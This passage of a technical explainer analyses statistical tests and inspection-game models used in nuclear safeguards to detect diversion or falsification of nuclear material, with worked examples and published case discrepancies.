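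Against the double test, the most successful strategy in the manual's table is to hide 375 kg in large false entries and 750 kg in small ones, and to remove another 375 kg without falsifying the records. It escapes detection with a probability of 0.095. The table varies the shares only in steps of a quarter, so the diverter's best chance is at least that high. Most of the difference between the double test and MUF-D comes from small false entries. If the diverter makes no large false entries, the best chance of escaping detection is 0.02 against MUF-D and at least 0.076 against the double test.

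The correlation matters more for these escape probabilities than for false alarms. Errors that make MUF look harmless tend to make *D* look more suspicious, so both tests miss a loss less often than they would if they were independent. Assuming independence would raise the calculated escape probability from 0.095 to 0.126. According to the manual, ignoring the correlation can lead to "totally erroneous conclusions".

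At the mixed fuel plant, the loss is 8 kg of plutonium and the false alarm probability is 2.5 percent. The table omits large false entries because the diverter gains nothing from them here. The item tests are more likely to detect them than the other tests are to detect the loss. The figures for the double test come from the manual, and those for MUF-D follow from its formulas.

| Removed with true records (kg) | Hidden by small false entries (kg) | Escape from MUF-D | Escape from the double test |
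|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The double test is better than MUF-D if the diverter keeps all records true, but it performs much worse if the diverter splits the loss between falsified and true records, because each test then has a smaller amount to detect. The split hardly affects MUF-D, which responds to the total loss. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic found that the diverter's best split against the double test makes each part roughly the same number of standard deviations of the statistic meant to detect it. In this example, the diverter would hide about 5 kg with falsified data and remove 3 kg with true records, which raises the chance of escape to 0.79.

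The double test also had a small advantage in these comparisons because its thresholds allowed slightly too many false alarms. The manual took the thresholds from a chart by Avenhaus and Beedgen, which appears to assume that false alarms from the two tests often coincide. They rarely do, so by the manual's figures the total false alarm probability is 5.6 percent instead of 5 at the uranium plant and 2.7 percent instead of 2.5 at the mixed fuel plant. With equal thresholds that keep the uranium total close to 5 percent, the diverter's chance of escape is at least 0.103.

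### Why MUF-D gives the best guarantee

The manual says that MUF-D's advantage holds in general, not just in these two examples, and credits the proof to a 1979 paper by Avenhaus and Frick. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu (1980), in *Verification of Nuclear Material Balances*, set out the argument for a single balance period. They assume that the errors are normally distributed with known variances and that the operator and inspector have no errors in common. They also assume that an operator who falsifies a stratum misstates every item in it by the same amount, so falsification doesn't change the variance of *D*.

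Suppose the inspector knew that the diverter had hidden an amount *F* with false entries and removed an amount *T* with true records. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the test with the highest detection probability compares how likely the data are under that diversion with how likely they are if nothing is missing. With normal errors, this comes down to testing a weighted sum of MUF and −*D*. The detection probability is Φ(δ − *z*), where

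$$\delta^2 = \frac{(F+T)^2}{\sigma_D^2-\sigma_{\text{MUF}}^2} + \frac{T^2}{\sigma_{\text{MUF}}^2}$$

Without shared errors, the denominator of the first term is the variance of MUF-D, and this term depends only on the total loss. The second term grows with *T*, the amount removed with true records, so a diverter minimises δ by setting *T* to zero and falsifying records for the whole loss. The best weights are then equal, which makes the test statistic MUF-D.

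MUF-D has the same detection probability for every split of the loss, so the diverter gains nothing by choosing a different one. The inspector cannot guarantee a higher detection probability with another test, because no test is more likely to detect a fully falsified loss. MUF-D is still the result when the calculation allows for shared errors, but the diverter's best choice is then to remove a little of the material with true records, which would be about 0.85 kg of the 8 kg at the mixed fuel plant.

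MUF helps the inspector detect a hidden loss even when none of the loss shows up in MUF, because the inspector can use MUF to remove the operator's measurement errors from *D*. If the operator of the uranium plant hides 600 kg by misstating every item equally, then at a 5 percent false-alarm rate a test of *D* detects the loss 66 percent of the time, and a test of MUF-D detects it 91 percent of the time.

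The proof concerns the diverter's best split, and other tests can do better against other splits. Avenhaus and colleagues show that the double test can beat MUF-D for some splits if the variance of *D* is more than twice that of MUF. In one of their examples, the standard deviations are 7.25 kg for *D* and 2.89 kg for MUF, and the loss is 5 kg. MUF-D detects the loss 19 percent of the time. A double test with a 2.5 percent false alarm probability for each half detects it 43 percent of the time if the operator keeps true records, but only 13 percent if the operator falsifies records to hide the whole loss. When the variance of *D* was less than twice that of MUF, they found only examples in which MUF-D did better for every split, but they did not establish whether this is true in general.

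The assumption of equal falsification is the most restrictive. If an operator falsifies only some items, this changes the variance of *D* and sometimes the shape of its distribution, so the proof no longer applies. However, the manual's two examples allow for a larger variance under falsification, and MUF-D still gives the better guarantee in both.

### The likelihood-ratio test

An inspector who doesn't know the split between loss and falsification cannot choose the best weights for it. Goldman and Beedgen (1982), in *The Use of (D,MUF) and Maximum-Likelihood Methods for Detecting Falsification and Diversion*, avoid this problem by finding the non-negative amounts of loss and falsification that best fit the data. Their test raises an alarm if these amounts fit much better than zero loss and zero falsification.

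In this model, the operator and the inspector each have a complete material balance, with independent errors. On average, the inspector's balance equals the true loss, and the operator's equals the true loss minus the amount the operator has falsified. MUF is the operator's balance and *D* is the operator's balance minus the inspector's, so MUF-D is the inspector's balance.

In their example, the inspector's balance is 3 kg and the operator's is 1 kg, each with a standard deviation of 1 kg. At a 5 percent false alarm probability, the double test accepts this result because neither the operator's 1 kg nor the 2 kg difference is large enough to raise an alarm. The likelihood-ratio test does raise an alarm. When the best estimates of loss and falsification are both positive, as here, its statistic is the sum of the squares of the two balances, each measured in standard deviations. This gives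 1 + 9 = 10, and the threshold is a little under 5. MUF-D is 3 kg, so it would also raise an alarm.

The tests disagree in the opposite direction if the operator's balance shows a loss of 3 kg and the inspector's shows a gain of 3 kg. The double test raises an alarm because of the operator's figure, but the likelihood-ratio test does not, because the inspector's measurements suggest that the plant has too much material.

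Goldman and Beedgen calculated detection probabilities for cases where the amount falsified is no larger than the amount diverted. The table gives the results for a loss of 3 kg, again with standard deviations of 1 kg and a 5 percent false alarm probability. The recalculated and MUF-D columns follow from their model.

| Falsified (kg) | Double test, as printed | Double test, recalculated | Likelihood ratio | MUF-D |
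|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The printed figures for the double test seem to contain the same mistake as the chart in the manual. They can be reproduced only by assuming that MUF and −*D* tend to rise together, whereas in the model the operator's error affects them in opposite directions. The recalculation corrects this and gives each half of the test a false-alarm probability of 2.5 percent. The likelihood-ratio test still performs much better than the double test.

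Goldman and Beedgen did not include MUF-D in their comparison. The likelihood-ratio test is more likely than MUF-D to detect the loss if the operator falsifies little or nothing, and less likely if the operator falsifies most of the loss. A diverter who knew which test to expect would falsify all 3 kg, so the inspector can count on a detection probability of only 0.85 with the likelihood-ratio test, compared with 0.91 with MUF-D. The difference matters more when the inspector's measurements are poor. If the inspector's standard deviation is 4 kg and the operator falsifies the whole 3 kg, the published probabilities are 0.13 for the likelihood-ratio test and 0.16 for the double test, while MUF-D's would be 0.19.

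Goldman and Beedgen's test also allows for falsification larger than the loss. They expected that ruling this out would improve detection further, but left it for later work.

### Finding the source of a discrepancy

In 1975, Avenhaus and Nakicenovic considered a proposal to transform MUF and *D* into two independent quantities, which would have simplified the mathematics. They rejected it because the inspectorate would want to know which original test had raised the alarm. A significant *D* points to the operator's declarations, and a significant MUF to a loss in the plant or an error in the balance. The transformed quantities would have no physical meaning, so an alarm from either would give the inspector little idea where to look.

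The same objection applies to MUF-D, although MUF-D is meaningful as an estimate of the missing amount. An MUF-D value of 600 units could come from a MUF of 600, a *D* of −600 or any mixture of the two. Beedgen's doctoral dissertation, *Statistische Untersuchungen zur optimalen Datenauswertungsprozedur in der internationalen Spaltstoffflußkontrolle*, also defends the double test on these grounds, even though it proves that MUF-D gives the better guarantee.

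Avenhaus and colleagues add a practical argument for separate tests. Operators sometimes test MUF for their own purposes. If the inspectorate tests a different number for the same period, the two parties can reach contradictory conclusions and need a complicated procedure to reconcile them.

But they note that MUF-D doesn't depend on the operator's systematic error. To set a threshold for MUF, the inspector needs to know how large that error is, and an operator has a reason to exaggerate it. In the 100-item stratum, doubling the operator's stated systematic error from 1.2 to 2.4 units would raise the 5 percent threshold for MUF from 275 to 439 units, while the threshold for MUF-D would stay at 420.

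The inspector can keep MUF-D and still get most of the diagnostic benefit. The IAEA manual distinguishes principal tests, which have a controlled false alarm probability, from supplemental tests, which help explain a significant result. An inspector can use MUF-D to decide whether to raise an alarm, then look at *D* for each stratum and at the differences between shippers' and receivers' figures. The manual advises against undue concern over a few significant supplemental results, since some will occur by chance among so many tests.

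The double test won't always locate the problem. In the earlier plutonium example, MUF was 4.2 kg and *D* was −3.6 kg, and only their combination crossed its threshold. The double test would have raised no alarm, so it would not have indicated a source.

Under the 1982 manual, either MUF-D or the double test could serve as the principal test, alongside the item tests, with MUF-D preferred for its higher detection probability. The IAEA's 2022 glossary still includes MUF-D, described as the inspector's estimate of MUF. Its inclusion shows that the agency has kept the statistic, but not whether the agency now relies on a single test of MUF-D to decide when to raise an alarm.

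## The data verification game

MUF-D gives the best guarantee because a diverter who knows the inspector's test can split the loss in the way the test is least likely to detect. The inspector faces the same problem when choosing a sample. If the inspector measures mostly drums, a diverter does better to falsify the records of other containers, and once the inspector switches to those, the drums become the easier target. Each side's best choice depends on what the other will do, so safeguards statisticians have used game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions.

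*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) presents inspection as an extension of the ordinary hypothesis test. In an inspection, the operator decides whether the null hypothesis is true, whereas no one in a drug trial decides whether the drug works. The operator may also have a reason to hide that decision.

### Players and payoffs

The operator decides whether to comply and, if not, how much to falsify in each stratum. The inspector decides how many items to measure in each stratum, which test to use and where to set the threshold. Avenhaus (2004) gives each player a payoff for every outcome in *Applications of Inspection Games*. A payoff is a number for how good or bad the outcome is for that player. The numbers below are invented, but their order follows his model.

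| Outcome | Inspector's payoff | Operator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Operator complies, no alarm | 0 | 0 |
| Operator complies, false alarm | −1 | −2 |
| Operator diverts, inspector detects it | −20 | −10 |
| Operator diverts, inspector misses it | −100 | +30 |

The inspector's main aim is deterrence, so even catching a diverter is a bad outcome for the inspector. A false alarm hurts both sides. For these reasons, *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) does not treat inspections with false alarms as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

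But once the operator has decided to divert an amount *M* and the two sides have agreed on a false alarm probability, each extra percentage point of detection probability lowers the operator's payoff by 0.4 and raises the inspector's by 0.8. Other payoffs would change the sizes of these effects but not their directions. The inspector therefore wants the highest possible detection probability and the operator the lowest, so the detection probability can serve as the payoff in a zero-sum game, the inner game. In the outer game, the operator compares the best result it can get from diverting with the result of complying.

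*Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) also restricts a defender to decision rules whose false alarm probability stays within a fixed limit.

### Dividing a budget between two strata

Take the stratum of 100 drums again, with a combined random error of 10 units per drum and a systematic error of 2. Add a stratum of 50 cylinders that hold about 400 units each, with errors of 20 and 4 units. Both belong to the closing inventory, and their systematic errors are independent. It takes one hour to measure a drum and four hours to measure a cylinder, and the inspector has 90 hours. The operator wants to hide a loss of 1,350 units by overstating every drum by μ₁ and every cylinder by μ₂. The two players' choices must satisfy

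$$n_1 + 4n_2 = 90, \qquad 100\,\mu_1 + 50\,\mu_2 = 1350$$

Avenhaus and colleagues solved this game for any number of strata in their 1983 study of the German uranium plant. The solution starts with the best test for given sample sizes and a given falsification. The average difference in a stratum has the variance *v* = σ_R²/*n* + σ_S². By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test weights each stratum's average difference by μ/*v*, so a stratum counts for more if the falsification there is large or the measurements are precise. The detection probability is Φ(δ − *z*), where

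$$\delta^2 = \frac{\mu_1^2}{v_1} + \frac{\mu_2^2}{v_2}$$

The diverter wants δ to be as small as possible. At the best split, moving one unit of the loss from the drums to the cylinders no longer changes δ, which requires

$$\frac{\mu_1}{N_1 v_1} = \frac{\mu_2}{N_2 v_2}$$

Each stratum's share of the loss then equals its share of the variance of *D*, so the diverter hides most where the inspector's estimate is least certain. With this split, the weights μ/*v* in the best test are proportional to the numbers of items, *N*₁ and *N*₂, so the test statistic is *D* itself. δ then simplifies to *M*/σ_D.

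The inspector's remaining task is to make σ_D as small as the budget allows. If ε is the time needed to measure one item and *C* is the total time, the best sample size for stratum *i* is

$$n_i = C\,\frac{N_i\,\sigma_{Ri}/\sqrt{\varepsilon_i}}{\sum_k N_k\,\sigma_{Rk}\sqrt{\varepsilon_k}}$$

Larger strata and strata with larger random errors need more measurements. Systematic errors do not appear in the formula because a larger sample cannot reduce them. If each measurement in a stratum takes four times as long, the sample for that stratum is only halved.

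For the drums, *N*σ_R√ε is 1,000, and for the cylinders it is 2,000. The inspector should therefore measure 90 × 1,000/3,000 = 30 drums and 90 × 500/3,000 = 15 cylinders. The drums contribute 73,333 to the variance of *D* and the cylinders 106,667, for a total of 180,000 and a standard deviation of 424 units. The diverter's best split is 550 units from the drums and 800 from the cylinders, or 5.5 units per drum and 16 per cylinder. With a 5 percent false alarm probability, the threshold is 698 units and the detection probability is 94 percent.

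These choices form a saddle point, meaning neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. If the diverter changes the split, the expected value of *D* is still 1,350 units, and the detection probability stays at 94 percent. The table shows what happens if the inspector changes the sample instead. The third column assumes the diverter keeps the 550/800 split and the inspector uses the best test against it. In the last column, the diverter knows the new sample sizes and adjusts the split.

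| Drums measured | Cylinders measured | Detection, same split | Detection, adjusted split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 92% | 88% |
| 30 | 15 | 94% | 94% |
| 50 | 10 | 93% | 92% |
| 70 | 5 | 89% | 80% |
| 90 | 0 | 78% | 5% |

Moderate departures from the best allocation do little harm, but leaving out a stratum is a serious mistake because the diverter can move the whole loss there. At the Buffalo reprocessing plant, Avenhaus and Nakicenovic found that nearly all the verification effort should go to the product, but they still proposed measuring at least one batch each of input and waste.

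The formula also treats sample sizes as continuous, so it can give fractions of a measurement. For a loss of 35 kg of uranium-235 at the German plant, spread over every item in three strata, Avenhaus and colleagues calculated that 0.29 chemical analyses would give a 95 percent chance of detection. In practice, an inspector would have to round up to one analysis, and would need three to cover all three strata.

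### Guaranteed detection probability

The 94 percent in the example is a guaranteed detection probability, which Avenhaus and Nakicenovic define as the highest detection probability the inspector can achieve when the operator responds with the strategy that minimizes it. Any other diversion strategy is at least as likely to be detected, so the inspector does not have to predict what the operator will do.

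However, the guarantee covers only the strategies in the model, and in this model the operator falsifies every item in a stratum equally. Suppose the operator instead removes the 1,350 units from four cylinders. The inspector, who measures 15 cylinders, has a 23 percent chance of missing all four, and the D test detects the loss only 72 percent of the time. Adding item tests raises the detection rate only to a little under 80 percent.

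Avenhaus and colleagues could not fully solve the game with partial falsification. They solved a restricted version in which the inspector always uses *D*, and found that the diverter should falsify half the items in each stratum. In the example, that means overstating 50 drums by 9 units and 25 cylinders by 36, which reduces the detection probability only to 92 percent. The four-cylinder strategy is much better for the diverter, so the restricted solution doesn't provide a guarantee either. It gives the same sample allocation as before, which is some support for the allocation but not for the 94 percent figure. An inspector worried about concentrated losses needs a larger sample of cylinders, or a plan that uses both kinds of test, like those Krieger and colleagues studied.

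### When compliance pays

The outer game determines whether a 94 percent detection probability is enough to deter diversion. With a detection probability of *p*, the operator's expected payoff from diverting is −10*p* + 30(1 − *p*), or 30 − 40*p*. Complying has an expected payoff of −0.1, because it carries a 5 percent chance of a false alarm with a payoff of −2. A rational operator complies if 30 − 40*p* is less than −0.1, which means that *p* must exceed 75.25 percent. At 94 percent, diverting has an expected payoff of about −7.5, so the operator complies.

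More generally, let *d* be the operator's gain from undetected diversion, *b* the loss from detected diversion and *f* the cost of a false alarm. The compliance condition, rearranged from Avenhaus's version, is

$$p > \frac{d + f\alpha}{b + d}$$

If false alarms do not harm the operator, deterrence depends only on the detection probability and the ratio of *d* to *b*. When the gain equals the loss, any detection probability above 50 percent deters diversion. When the gain is nine times the loss, the probability must exceed 90 percent. The 94 percent in the example would deter an operator whose gain was up to 15 times the loss. Heavier penalties can therefore substitute for better measurements, if someone can impose them.

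Avenhaus and Krieger call an inspection system effective if it makes compliance the operator's equilibrium strategy, and efficient if it does so with the least inspection effort. By these definitions, the 90-hour inspection is effective but inefficient. Measuring 12 drums and 6 cylinders would take 36 hours and give a detection probability of 76 percent, just enough to deter this operator.

To illustrate efficiency, they consider a store of 100 sealed casks of spent fuel, with three possible inspection dates during the year. The aim is to limit the expected time between a diversion and its detection to six months. A single inspection can achieve this by checking 84 seals, while three inspections would have to check 46 each. The single inspection is more efficient because it requires fewer checks and less travel, unless 84 seals are too many to check in one day.

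### What the inspector gains by announcing the plan

A detection probability above the compliance threshold deters diversion only if the operator expects the inspection to take place. Suppose the inspector can decide in each period whether to verify the data. If the operator is certain to comply, verification brings only the risk of a false alarm, so the inspector would rather skip it. But if the inspector skips verification, the operator would rather divert.

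Avenhaus shows that when false alarms are possible, this game has no equilibrium in which the operator always complies. Instead, each player chooses at random between two options, with probabilities that leave the other player indifferent between theirs. With the payoffs above and a 94 percent detection probability, the inspector verifies in 80 percent of periods. The operator diverts in about one period out of 1,500, although a treaty is meant to prevent any diversion.

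The result changes if the inspector commits to a plan and announces it. In Avenhaus's "inspector leadership" game, the inspector always verifies and announces the false alarm probability in advance. The operator can then calculate the detection probability and respond to it. For the sample of 30 drums and 15 cylinders, the calculation gives:

| Announced false alarm probability | Detection probability | Operator's payoff from diverting | Operator's payoff from complying |
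|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54% | +8.5 | −0.002 |
| 1% | 80% | −2.2 | −0.02 |
| 5% | 94% | −7.5 | −0.1 |

The operator diverts if the false alarm probability is below about 0.6 percent, complies if it is above, and is indifferent at exactly that value. Since the inspector also wants to avoid false alarms, it should announce exactly this value. Avenhaus shows that the operator then complies in equilibrium. If the operator diverted, the inspector could secure compliance by raising the false alarm probability very slightly. A real inspector would want some margin, and 1 percent would already make diversion clearly unprofitable. Honest operators would then face one-fifth as many false alarms as at the agreed 5 percent.

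The inspector announces the number of measurements and the test, but not which drums will be selected. The inspector loses nothing by this in the inner game, because the guaranteed detection probability is calculated for a diverter who already knows the plan. Avenhaus and Krieger add that only the inspector can use the advantage of announcing. An inspectorate can publish its procedures and keep to them, but an operator who intends to cheat cannot credibly announce how.

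They trace the idea to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 work on pricing, which Michael Maschler applied to inspections in 1966. The idea also works when an inspector has to spread a few visits over many periods. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that an inspector who can commit to a randomised schedule leads the other party to act legally as long as any inspections remain. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends the principle to inspections over time with false alarms, and also finds that the inspected party complies under reasonable assumptions.

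### Wrong error sizes and leaked samples

The calculations assume that the inspector knows the size of the measurement errors, but the inspector can only roughly estimate it from past paired data. A wrong value affects the threshold much more than the allocation. Suppose the random error for cylinders is 40 units instead of 20. The best sample would then be 18 drums and 18 cylinders. With the correct threshold, this sample would detect the 1,350-unit loss 73 percent of the time, and the original sample would detect it 71 percent of the time. But an inspector who kept the old threshold of 698 units would raise a false alarm in 13 percent of inspections where the operator is honest, instead of 5 percent.

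Assuming that the diverter knows the plan is cautious, and it does no harm as long as the selection of items stays secret. If the operator learned which 30 drums and 15 cylinders the inspector would measure, it could falsify only the others, and the detection probability would fall to 5 percent. The same would happen if the operator could revise its declarations after seeing the selection, so the declarations have to be final before the inspector draws the sample.

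In *Statistical Concepts of Deceit and Detection*, Sanborn reaches a similar conclusion from a general model of treaty verification. How well the inspected party can falsify its reports depends on what it knows about the inspector's information, and the inspector can limit that knowledge by acting at random. Unless the false reports are perfect, the inspector can use them as evidence against the inspected party.

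### Whose payoffs?

Avenhaus and Krieger accept that analysts can often estimate only very roughly, or not at all, what a state would gain from secretly obtaining plutonium or lose if caught. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, models this uncertainty by assuming that one party to a treaty does not know whether the other would prefer to comply even without the threat of detection.

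Much of the inspector's plan does not depend on the payoffs. The sample of 30 drums and 15 cylinders is the best allocation against any operator who falsifies whole strata, whether or not the operator can be deterred. Avenhaus and Krieger found similar "robust" strategies for the timing of inspections. In one game, a thorough inspection at the end of the year always detects a diversion, and the inspector can add one surprise visit after the first, second or third quarter. The best strategy is to choose these dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A diversion that starts at the beginning of any of the first three quarters then goes undetected for 11/6 quarters on average. For a diversion at the start of the year, the average is 1/3 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 + 1/6 × 3 = 11/6.

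The operator complies if the penalty exceeds 11/6 times the gain per quarter. The inspector doesn't need to know whether the penalty is that large, because the same probabilities are an equilibrium strategy in both cases. In several of the other games, this holds only if there are no false alarms. In the data verification game, too, the payoffs determine which false alarm probability the inspector should announce.

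Payoffs are harder to ignore when one inspectorate deals with many states. If the gain from diversion equals the penalty for one state and is nine times the penalty for another, deterring them requires detection probabilities above 50 and 90 percent, respectively. A uniform standard of 80 percent would use more inspection effort than necessary on the first state and fail to deter the second. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2003) studies how an inspector should divide fixed resources among states, and what resources would be needed to deter every violation. But an international agency can hardly publish a ranking of how tempted its members are to cheat. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that IAEA administrators wanted a common technical standard anyway, and that the American statistician Carl Bennett said they were "looking for a technical solution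 of a political problem".

Another objection, from officials, is that these models treat states that have ratified a treaty as potential cheats. Avenhaus replies that the models have to include cheating to show that compliance is an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no player gains by deviating, so the analyst has to calculate what each player would gain or lose by deviating.

### A diverter who takes less than the goal amount

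The inspector's allocation and the D test don't depend on *M*, so an inspector can use both without knowing how much the operator wants to divert. However, the guarantee depends on *M*. The table assumes that the operator's gain is proportional to the amount diverted, with the same penalty of 10 for detection and a 5 percent false alarm probability.

| Amount diverted | Gain if undetected | Detection probability | Payoff from diverting |
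|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 10 | 28% | +4.4 |
| 900 | 20 | 68% | −0.5 |
| 1,350 | 30 | 94% | −7.5 |

Compliance has a payoff of −0.1, so this operator would divert 450 units but not the goal amount of 1,350. An inspection that deters a large diversion can therefore leave a smaller one profitable.

In nuclear safeguards, the usual justification for a fixed goal is that a state gains little from less material than a weapon requires. The first row of the table does not apply if 450 units are useless on their own. If they are valuable, even measuring all 150 items would not deter the diversion. It would take 300 hours and raise the detection probability for 450 units to only 39 percent, while deterrence requires just over 50 percent. With the original sample, the inspector could deter the smaller diversion only by accepting a false alarm probability of about 15 percent.

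## The smallest falsification that can be detected

In the game above, even measuring all 150 items would not have deterred the diversion of 450 units, because systematic error would have remained. Every test of *D* or MUF-D has such a limit, which the inspector can calculate before the inspection.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the test statistic. With a false alarm probability of 5 percent, the threshold is 1.645σ. If an amount *M* is missing or falsified, the statistic averages *M* and falls below *M* − 1.645σ only 5 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of an alarm, that point must be at or above the threshold:

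$$M - 1.645\,\sigma \ge 1.645\,\sigma, \qquad M_{\min} = 3.29\,\sigma$$

This is the detection limit. For the 100-item stratum, with its systematic error of 2 units per drum, it works out as follows:

| Items measured | Standard deviation of D | Alarm threshold | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 374 | 616 | 1,231 |
| 30 | 271 | 445 | 891 |
| 100 | 224 | 368 | 736 |
| 100, each measured endlessly | 200 | 329 | 658 |

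With 30 drums measured, the smallest detectable falsification is about 9 percent of the 10,000 units declared. Measuring the other 70 drums lowers this limit by only a sixth.

The alarm threshold is 446 units, half the detection limit. A falsification of that size raises an alarm only about half the time, because measurement error is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. With the stricter threshold of three standard deviations that Burr and colleagues use, a falsification must reach 1,258 units to have a 95 percent chance of detection.

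The formula assumes that falsification leaves σ unchanged, which is true only if the operator misstates every drum by the same amount. If the operator misstates half of them, the limit with 30 drums measured rises from 891 to about 950 units. If the operator empties ten drums, 1,000 units are missing, but the D test detects this only 85 percent of the time. The item tests detect it 98 percent of the time.

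At the mixed fuel plant in the IAEA manual, MUF-D has a standard deviation of 4.59 kg of plutonium. The detection limit is therefore about 15 kg, nearly twice the significant quantity of 8 kg. It rises to almost 17 kg if the operator hides the whole loss with small false entries, under the manual's assumption that such entries widen the distribution of MUF-D. Even without any random error, the limit would be more than 13.8 kg.

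### Throughput and error

To detect 8 kg of plutonium with these probabilities, the inspector needs a standard deviation of at most 8/3.29, or about 2.43 kg. Whether a plant can meet this depends mainly on its size. Systematic errors grow in proportion to the material, so the overall error of a large plant is roughly a fixed percentage δ of the amount *A* that passes through between two inventories:

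$$M_{\min} = 3.29\,\delta A$$

The IAEA glossary lists the values of δ that the agency expects from different kinds of facility. Dividing 2.43 kg by each value gives the largest balance for which the 8 kg goal is achievable.

| Facility | Expected error of the balance | Most plutonium per balance |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 486 kg |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 243 kg |
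| Separate scrap store | 4% | 61 kg |
| Separate waste store | 25% | 10 kg |

These are optimistic figures for detecting falsification, because they leave out the inspector's errors, which MUF-D also contains.

Commercial reprocessing plants far exceed these sizes. Japan's Rokkasho plant can process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. An error of 1 percent is 80 kg, which gives a detection limit of 263 kg for an annual balance. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports a similar figure of 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, which Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 1990. Lyman treats this as the amount that must be missing before an inspector can rule out measurement error with 95 percent confidence. This overstates the amount by a factor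 of two, because a measured shortfall of 123 kg would already exceed the alarm threshold.

The goal was nearly achievable at the much smaller Tokai reprocessing plant. According to *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, a data sheet from the Japanese citizens' group CNIC, Tokai separated 259 kg of plutonium in 2004, while the planned test runs at Rokkasho would separate about 3.5 tonnes. At an error of 1 percent, the detection limit is 8.5 kg for Tokai and 115 kg for Rokkasho.

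Better instruments would have to reduce the overall error to 0.03 percent to detect 8 kg in 8,000 kg. The IAEA's target for the systematic error of a chemical analysis of plutonium oxide is 0.15 percent, five times as large, and that covers only one step of the measurement. The glossary explains that the agency set its standard values, including the 1 percent standard, from operating experience in the 1970s, so the
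 unchanged standard is weak evidence for Lyman's inference that measurements have hardly improved. In 2006, Shirley Johnson, who formerly led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, considered an error of 0.7 to 0.8 percent, which still gives a detection limit of about 184 to 211 kg.

The agency once used the formula to set a more modest standard, based on what a plant's measurements could detect. It called 3.29δ*A* the "expected accountancy capability". Lyman found no mention of this standard in the agency's 1991 criteria or its 2001 glossary, and suspects that dropping it concealed how poor the figures were.

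### Losses below the limit

A loss below the detection limit can still raise an alarm. The table shows the chance of detection at a 5 percent false alarm probability, assuming the loss does not widen the distribution.

| Plutonium missing | Mixed fuel plant (σ = 4.59 kg) | Large reprocessing plant (σ = 80 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 22% | 6% |
| 8 kg | 54% | 6% |
| 16 kg | 97% | 7% |
| 80 kg | almost 100% | 26% |
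| 160 kg | almost 100% | 64% |

The mixed fuel plant fails the 95 percent standard for 8 kg, but a diverter there would still be more likely than not to trigger an alarm. Under the game's compliance rule, ignoring losses from false alarms, that chance of detection would deter an operator whose gain from success is no greater than the penalty for being caught. At the large plant, the test would deter only an operator whose gain is less than about a fifteenth of the penalty.

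In *Can Bulk Nuclear Fuel Facilities Be Effectively Safeguarded?*, Jones (2020) argues that a 1 percent error at such plants can greatly exceed a significant quantity, and that countries without nuclear weapons should not have these plants. The table supports the first part of this argument for a single annual balance at a plant the size of Rokkasho, where the 6 percent chance of detection is almost the same as the false alarm rate. The argument is weaker for smaller plants, and closing the balance more often reduces the throughput each test covers.

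At the British reprocessing plant Thorp, a broken feed pipe leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. Nobody was hiding the loss, but according to Lyman, the plant's safeguards department noticed the accounting discrepancy only eight months after the leak began, though still before any safety detector picked up the leak. The goal for separated plutonium is detection within a month.

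### A discrepancy does not show intent

Even a loss or falsification well above the detection limit leaves the inspector with a question that the test cannot settle. If the operator adds an amount *F* to every declaration in a stratum, the model for the paired differences becomes

$$O_j - I_j = (S_O + F - S_I) + (R_{Oj} - R_{Ij})$$

The data depend only on the sum in the first bracket. An operator whose scale reads 8 units high (*S_O* = 8, *F* = 0) and an operator with a perfect scale who adds 8 units to every entry (*S_O* = 0, *F* = 8) produce the same distribution of differences, so no statistic calculated from those differences can distinguish the two operators.

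In the 100-item stratum, a shift of 8 units is four times the usual systematic error, so ordinary calibration error is an unlikely explanation. Other possible explanations include a botched calibration and falsification. Suppose that one inspection in 100 involves a calibration mistake of 8 units per drum, and one in 1,000 involves a falsification of the same size. Each is equally likely to raise an alarm when it occurs, so the alarms they cause will include ten mistakes for every falsification. Measuring more drums would give a more precise estimate of the shift but would not change this ratio.

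Innocent discrepancies can be large. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that European inspectors found an unacceptable amount of plutonium unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Cadarache, France, in 2002. The explanation, which took about two years to reach, was that inspectors and operators had used different measurement techniques and that old records defined some materials poorly. After the plant closed, its operator estimated that 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures where staff handle the material. Two weeks into the clean-up, workers had collected 22 kg, and the projected total was 39 kg.

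The IAEA does not have to prove that a state wanted a bomb, because its standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons counts removing material from peaceful use "for purposes unknown" as diversion. It still has to show that material is missing, not just that two measurements disagree. In 2011, its measurements at an Iranian laboratory differed from the operator's declaration by 19.8 kg of natural uranium and process waste. Kuperman and colleagues report that further analysis and clarifications from Iran reduced the discrepancy but had not fully resolved it by early 2013.

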